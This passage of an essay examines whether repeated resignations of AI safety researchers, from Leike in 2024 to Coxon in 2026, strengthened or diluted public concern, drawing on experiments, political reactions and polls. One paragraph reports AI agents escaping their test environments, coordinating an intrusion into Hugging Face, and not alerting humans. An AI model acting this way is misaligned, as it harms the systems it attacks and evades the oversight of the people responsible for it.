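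People may still have given the overlap some weight. In each of the first three experiments, average trust was slightly higher for separate sources, by between 0.06 and 0.17 standard deviations. With 80 people in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of about 0.44 standard deviations or more.

People did much better when the claim was about a bear. If four articles all rely on one student who says there was a bear, readers can easily tell that only one person claims to have seen it. But when several articles cite the same economist, a reader may assume the writers chose that economist because the argument was good. Yousif and colleagues concluded that the illusion is strongest when the answer is hard to observe.

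Some of the leavers' claims, such as those about whether Superalignment received a fifth of the computing power, are about matters of fact, like the bear sighting. Readers should be able to see that ten articles based on Kahn's investigation count as one source. The fear that OpenAI will not behave responsibly when it nears AGI is more like a forecast about Japan's economy, so repeated articles about it could look like growing agreement among experts, even if they all quote Kokotajlo.

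Later research showed that people can make the distinction with some help. A team at the University of New South Wales replicated the illusion with articles about a fictional tax policy, according to Open Forum's *Breaking the “illusion of consensus”*. The researchers suspected that people trusted separate experts no more than a single one because they assumed the experts had shared data or methods. When the team made clear that the experts had used independent data, participants gave the experts' agreement more weight. Similarly, an article about OpenAI would be more informative if it reported that Gretchen Krueger had decided to resign before she knew about Leike's departure, not just that both had left in the same week.

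People can also give overlapping evidence too little weight. Hossain and Okui (2019), in *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, found that participants overvalued moderately or strongly correlated signals but undervalued weakly correlated ones. Readers who made the same errors would give too much weight to several resignations from Superalignment in one spring and too little to Robinson's, which overlapped less with the others.

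### An experiment that would test the question

A direct test could use a fictional AI company and the text-message method from Pillai and colleagues. Over three weeks, five groups would receive different news about the company, mixed with unrelated headlines so that everyone got the same number of messages.

| News about the company | What a comparison with the row above would measure |
|---|---|
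| One safety researcher resigns with a complaint, in one story | – |
| The same resignation appears in six stories | The effect of repeated coverage |
| Six researchers from one team resign after the same quarrel and make the same complaint | The effect of more people leaving |
| Six researchers from different teams resign separately and make the same complaint | Whether readers notice that the decisions are more independent |
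| Six researchers from different teams resign separately, each with a different complaint | The effect of new arguments |

On the last day, everyone would read the same story about one more resignation. Before and after reading it, they would estimate the chance that the company neglects safety, and say how angry they were and whether they wanted outside inspectors. Their final answers would measure the combined effect of all the departures, and the change from before to after would measure the effect of the latest one.

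Groups that had already seen six resignations might change their beliefs less even without dilution, because people who are already 95% sure can't become much surer, and a careful reasoner learns little from an event that was likely anyway. The researchers should therefore also ask participants how likely such a resignation would be at a careful company and at a careless one. They could then use Bayes' rule to calculate the change that each person's own estimates imply. If people changed their beliefs less than that after six resignations but not after one, repetition would have made them underreact.

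Some participants could play a version with a correct answer, like Enke and Zimmermann's guessing game. A computer would secretly make one in five companies careless. Each researcher at a careless company would have a 60% chance of resigning, compared with 20% at a careful one. Participants would earn money for accurate estimates. This version would measure reasoning errors more precisely, but it would leave out the anger and boredom that real news can cause.

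The experiment would need about 1,100 participants in each group, or 5,500 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.12 standard deviations, the size Yousif and colleagues found between separate and shared sources in their first experiment. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would take about 400 per group.

To test for a cry-wolf effect, the researchers could tell half of each group, just before the final story, that a year had passed without an accident. They could also vary the complaints, so that some departing staff predicted a disaster and others said the company had broken a promise about resources. A year without an accident is some evidence against a prediction of imminent disaster, but none against a claim that the company broke its promise. If participants lost as much faith in the claim about the promise as in the prediction, they would be treating every warning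 as a false alarm.

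## How companies, politicians and the public responded

OpenAI made its clearest concessions in 2024, within four months of the first public complaints. Departures in 2025 brought fewer visible results. In September 2026, a little-known researcher resigned from Anthropic, and four days later the heads of the leading AI companies called for slower development.

### The concessions of 2024

OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, eleven days after Jan Leike explained his resignation, and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards. Sam Altman and several of his managers sat on it, so at first the company was largely checking itself. In September OpenAI made it an independent board committee with the power to delay a launch. Zico Kolter chaired it, and Altman was no longer a member.

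OpenAI retreated on its exit contracts in the same weeks, but documents contributed at least as much to that as resignations did. Leike's departure made people ask why others who had left had kept quiet. Kelsey Piper had seen the documents and OpenAI could not deny their contents, so they probably achieved more than many further resignations would have without them.

Politicians took longer to respond. On 22 July five senators led by Brian Schatz wrote to Altman, asking whether OpenAI would honour its promise to give 20% of its computing power to safety work and stop enforcing its bans on criticism. About ten days later Altman wrote on X that at least 20% would go to safety work across the whole company. He also promised the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, early access to the next model.

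Altman's answer changed the 2023 pledge, though it sounded generous. The original pledge was for research on controlling AI much smarter than people, whereas "safety" across a whole company can include filters that stop ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice. His public commitment to the senators still guaranteed no share for the research Leike had led.

In August Senator Chuck Grassley asked for copies of OpenAI's employment and exit agreements, after whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that the agreements discouraged staff from reporting to the authorities. The first wave of departures had changed how OpenAI treated staff who left, but it did not lead to a law. William Saunders testified to the Senate in September, and twelve days later California's governor vetoed the AI safety bill that Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo had defended.

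### What changed in late 2024 and 2025

Miles Brundage, Richard Ngo, Rosie Campbell and Steven Adler all left in the last months of 2024, and OpenAI announced nothing comparable in response. This could be because each new departure carried less weight, or because of what the departing staff wanted. Brundage wanted to publish freely, which he could do after leaving, and Adler wanted regulation of every lab, which OpenAI could not provide alone.

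Former employees had more success when they acted together. In April 2025, 12 of them asked to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, opposing the company's plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Eight of the 12 were among the 30 departed safety staff counted earlier, including Todor Markov, who had given no public reason when he left. In May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The company credited its talks with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had the legal power to obstruct the plan. Many other groups also objected, so it is impossible to measure how much the former employees influenced the decision.

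California then passed a narrower AI law in September 2025. It protects certain employees of leading AI companies who report catastrophic dangers, and it requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The signatories of the "right to warn" letter had asked companies for much the same thing 16 months earlier. Grassley had introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers in May 2025. The number of news stories about the departing staff in 2025 is an incomplete measure of their influence because it leaves out these legislative efforts.

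### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 news broke that AI agents had hacked the company Hugging Face, and OpenAI's models turned out to be responsible. Later that month more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). The number of signatories later passed 1,300.

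In 2024, four current OpenAI employees signed the "right to warn" letter, all anonymously. This time, 394 employees signed. OpenAI had about 4,500 staff that March and was growing quickly, so the signatories made up at most 9% of the company, compared with well under 1% in 2024. Some signatories also gave their reasons under their own names. Deseret News (2026) quoted Thomas Neil James Shadwell of OpenAI, who wanted defenders to have enough time to prepare for the most advanced models, and Fin Moorhouse of Google DeepMind, who compared pacing to the control rods in the first nuclear reactor.

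The employees who signed the letter had not resigned, so no count of departures includes them, but their signatures are direct evidence of opinion inside the companies. However, the letter called for tools to slow AI down if necessary, and someone could sign it while thinking their own employer behaved well.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, aged 27, left Anthropic after four months there, having previously worked at OpenAI. He had spent three years on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from an enormous body of data, and was not safety staff. On 8 September he wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity by 2030, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

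Coxon wrote that staff at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake, while staff at Anthropic understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) dated his post to Monday, but most other reports correctly said Tuesday. The number X assigns to each post encodes the time it was made, and Coxon's was made just after 8 p.m. on Tuesday in New York.

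Coxon's post had more than 150 million views by Thursday afternoon (Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*). Leike's thread of May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's letter on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about a million in two days. One user can view a post several times, so the Associated Press went too far when it reported that Coxon had reached more than 100 million people overnight (Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Even with a generous allowance for repeat views, his audience was many times larger than Leike's.

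Coxon had less evidence than Leike, who had led the research at issue and could point to a published promise that a reporter then checked. Forlini objected that Coxon offered no documents, named no project that should stop and proposed no law. Ian Krietzberg, a journalist at Puck, told readers that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company, because he had revealed nothing private about them. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would have to.

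His sincerity is easier to establish. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Forlini thought this protected him from the charge of profiting from a race he condemned. The equity he still owned in OpenAI doesn't make his warning suspect, because he was criticising OpenAI too and stood to lose money if investors believed him.

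### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied 83 minutes after Coxon's post, going by the same numbering. He wrote that Coxon was right about what people at the company believed, and he put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, posted about five hours later. He said that he was speaking for himself and that the most senior employees were the most concerned. A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and by 19 September he had resigned as well.

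Nolan considered this the main difference from earlier resignations. A company can describe one departing employee as disgruntled or ill-informed, but that is hard to do when the head of the relevant research agrees and still works there. Hubinger and Marks also had more to lose than someone who had already left.

They confirmed that serious people at Anthropic hold this belief, but not that it is correct. All of them worked for one company and had presumably discussed the subject often, so their estimates are far from independent. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026), who writes about AI research, thinks that working at such companies distorts people's forecasts. Lambert accepts that AI could cause disasters such as attacks on vital infrastructure, but considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing.

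Nolan, by contrast, pointed to a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, most of whom had no connection with Anthropic. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question specified a loss of control over advanced AI. Unlike Hubinger's estimate, those figures were not limited to ten years, so his estimate is more alarming than the comparison suggests.

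### Congress and the White House

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted his bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch" that a human could use on any AI system. Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ted Cruz, a conservative Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". In 2024, five senators took more than two months to send a letter after Leike's complaint.

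The quick response did not produce a law. The House had four working days left before a six-week recess, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote only on a narrow bill about data centres. Solender (2026) reported in *Scoop* that one group had asked him to cancel the recess. By 14 September House Democrats were asking him to delay it until Congress had passed safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026). Many Democrats spoke of AI as an issue to take up in 2027. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited Coxon with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the debate behind one bill, but the bill was still a long way from a vote.

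President Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and said that a slowdown would only help China. A senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The dilution view predicts this reaction from someone who has heard similar warnings before, as the Democrat evidently had.

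### Four chief executives in nine hours

On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that companies must slow the pace at which they make AI more capable. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the essay appeared at 10 a.m. in New York. An hour later Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Altman agreed at 12:30, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction of the plan at 7 p.m.

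*Ten days that changed the course of AI*, a Reuters reconstruction (Bensinger and Seetharaman, 2026), called Coxon's resignation the turning point. The order of events supports this, but Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that two other things had convinced him: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet.

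Amodei's essay omits Coxon, but that proves little, because an executive has little reason to credit an employee who has just denounced the company. The essay does draw on the letter that staff signed in July. Amodei used the letter's phrase "pacing the frontier" for his plan and linked the phrase to the letter's website.

Berkowitz suggested that, with elections 51 days away and legislators looking for something to do, companies might avoid harsher rules by volunteering for restraint. On this account, Coxon alarmed Congress, which in turn alarmed the executives. This fits the timing better than the idea that Amodei, who had worked on AI risk for a decade, learned something about it from a resignation. Coxon may therefore have affected the timing of the executives' statements more than their views.

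Some of the sacrifices were also less new than they seemed. Altman said OpenAI would not list on the stock market that year because it had too much safety work to do, but Nolan had reported three days earlier that the listing had already slipped towards 2027. David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he said, their statements were an attempt to get rules written in their favour.

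Anthropic did commit to one step immediately, promising outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's, so that they could check whether it kept its safety promises. By the end of September, AI companies were discussing audits of one another, and the United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026). By 13 October, six companies had signed an accord with the White House. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, set out principles for legislation. No response on this scale followed the OpenAI resignations of 2024.

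### Why this one spread

Lambert compares the public to damp ground, on which for years each warning about AI risk smouldered among those already interested and then went out. In this comparison, the Hugging Face attack and AI's mathematical breakthroughs had dried the ground by September 2026. In the attack, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents escaped their test environments, and about 700 followed one leader into Hugging Face's systems. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reported that at most six considered alerting a human and none did. OpenAI also admitted, when it launched its Astra model on 3 September, that its systems were becoming harder to monitor.

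Lambert's second explanation is "opportunistic media coordination". Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted, and Kokotajlo's interview with Joe Rogan, one of the world's most popular podcasters, came out the same day. Lambert also suspects, without proof, that Coxon asked AI safety groups to spread the post. He sees no conspiracy and thinks nobody expected the result. Ordinary publicity alone is a weak explanation, since Zoë Hitzig wrote in the New York Times opinion pages in February and drew no similar response.

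Lichtenberg puts more weight on hostility to data centres, the buildings that house AI chips. Opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, and by September at least 71% of Americans opposed having one nearby. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes nationwide protests in July. People angry about electricity bills may have been more willing to believe the worst of AI companies, although fearing higher bills is very different from fearing extinction. Lichtenberg also says luck may have played a part. Once a post becomes visible enough, people see it everywhere and find it more plausible for that reason, whether or not it is true.

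Comparing Coxon's resignation with three earlier warnings narrows the possibilities.

| | Leike, May 2024 | Sharma, February 2026 | Letter, July 2026 | Coxon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views on X | 6.1 million | About 1 million in two days | – | Over 150 million in two days |
| Public knew that AI agents had hacked companies | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Opposition to data centres | Barely visible | Becoming a majority | Majority | Majority |
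| Prominent serving staff endorsed the warning | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Someone gave up a job | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Earlier resignations by OpenAI safety staff with a public complaint | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The response to Coxon's resignation shows that the public had not become permanently numb, even though the audience had fallen from 6 million to 1 million by February 2026. People may still have felt a milder fatigue that a frightening summer overcame, and nobody can know whether his post would have spread even further if no one had resigned before him.

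The last row is hard to reconcile with the accumulation view. OpenAI's safety staff had made the same number of public complaints by February as by September, so a growing number of resignations cannot explain why Coxon drew 150 times as many views as Sharma. The earlier exits may still have been necessary, because they supplied experienced critics, such as Kokotajlo, whom journalists could call when the story broke. Nolan and Lichtenberg both mentioned Coxon alongside people who had left earlier, which gave readers a reason to take an unknown 27-year-old seriously.

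The July letter had alarming incidents behind it, the support of current staff and more than a thousand names, but it drew a much smaller political reaction than Coxon did. Incidents and staff support were therefore not enough on their own. Coxon added a personal sacrifice and a blunt claim about death within the decade. He also benefited from what came out in August and early September, including the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. These conditions had not all been present together before, so one case is not enough to establish which mattered most.

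Leike's and Coxon's posts also differ in subject, although Lichtenberg calls them "nearly identical". Leike wrote mainly about OpenAI's priorities, while Coxon wrote about everyone's survival. A reader who doesn't care how OpenAI divides up its chips could ignore Leike's post and still worry about Coxon's.

The audience had also changed. Forlini, who covers AI every day, began her article wearily with "Another day, another doomsday AI post". She also wrote that a friend who reports on the arts had asked her about the coming apocalypse, the first time the subject had come up among those friends. Specialists may have grown tired of such warnings while most of Coxon's readers were seeing one for the first time. If so, fatigue among people who follow AI is a poor guide to how the general public reacted.

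### David Robinson, three weeks later

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in early October tested whether the new attention would last. He was better placed than Coxon to describe a company's safety work, and his essay included much of what Forlini had found missing, including an explanation for the failures and a proposal for preventing them.

His peers responded with respect. Others demanded that departing employees disclose their shareholdings, and some were impatient with yet another open letter. OpenAI addressed the substance and listed the precautions it was taking, whereas neither it nor Anthropic had answered NPR's questions about Coxon.

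The demand that former employees disclose their shares is reasonable, but the significance of a holding depends on which company it is in. A former employee who still owns part of OpenAI loses money if a warning lowers the company's value, so the holding makes their criticism more credible and their praise less so. Shares in a competitor have the opposite effect. Disclosure would help readers judge farewells like Ilya Sutskever's as much as essays like Robinson's. People who ask for it are still weighing the evidence, which suggests they have not started ignoring warnings.

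Impatience with open letters looks more like a sign that repetition weakened the warning. Some impatient readers may have stopped listening, but others may accept the warning and want the letter writers to do something more useful than publish. After September, the heads of the companies had themselves agreed that AI was moving too fast, so another insider who said so was confirming an official position, and readers could fairly ask what should happen next.

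Robinson's essay also competed for attention with the dismissal of three safety researchers two days earlier. There is no count of its readers to compare with the views of Coxon's post, so there is no basis for concluding that interest had fallen sharply within a month.

### What the polls measured

Three national polls came out in the month after Coxon's resignation. They found a worried public that wanted slower development.

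| Poll and publication date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CBS News, 18 September | Whether AI development should slow or stop | Americans preferred to slow it |
| Quinnipiac, 30 September | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 25% not so or not at all |
| Quinnipiac, 30 September | Whether AI will do more harm or good in people's day-to-day lives | 53% more harm, 34% more good |
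| Quinnipiac, 30 September | What US companies should do about the pace of development | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC, 8 October | The speed of AI development | 64% "too fast" |

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the same poll, 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, while 33% were more worried about AI agents acting by themselves. The departing researchers had mostly warned about AI acting by itself, so the public had not simply adopted their view.

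Only one of these results can be compared directly with an earlier poll. Quinnipiac had also asked about AI's harm and good in daily life in March 2026, and it reported that the answers had changed little since then. The Hugging Face attack, the July letter and a resignation with 150 million views all came between the two polls. Either these events barely changed opinion, or a question about daily life is a poor way to detect fear of catastrophe, since a person can find AI useful at work and still think it might end badly.

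For the other questions, the nearest baselines are from 2023, before any of the exits. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that May, 61% of Americans said AI could threaten civilisation. In July 2023, a YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for regulation, found that 72% of voters wanted slower development and 8% wanted it faster. The 2026 figures look somewhat higher, but the wording differs, and small changes in wording can easily move an answer by ten points. For the same reason, although the 64% reported in AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) is lower than YouGov's 72% from three years earlier, it is not good evidence that Americans had become less worried.

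A better series comes from the Pew Research Center, which has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in late 2022 to 52% in August 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. It was 51% in August 2024, three months after Superalignment closed, and 50% in June 2025. National opinion did not visibly change after the first wave of resignations. Most people had probably never heard of them, and Pew's question is broad enough to cover jobs, schools and privacy as well as catastrophe.

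None of the autumn polls can separate the effect of a resignation from the effects of other events. When CBS News published its results on 18 September, Americans had also heard four chief executives call for restraint, and the companies had disclosed six more attacks by their models on 16 September. By the time AP-NORC published its results, OpenAI had dismissed three researchers and Robinson had published his essay. Quinnipiac introduced its findings by citing warnings about rogue AI agents and did not mention resignations.

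Pollsters could have measured the effect of reading Coxon's post by showing it to a random half of their respondents before asking about the danger, though only among the shrinking number of Americans who had not already read it. Asking people whether they had heard of Coxon would not isolate that effect, because those who had were probably following AI news more closely and may have been more worried to begin with. Asking new people the same question every day would work better than that, but the survey could have covered only the four days between Coxon's post and Amodei's essay.
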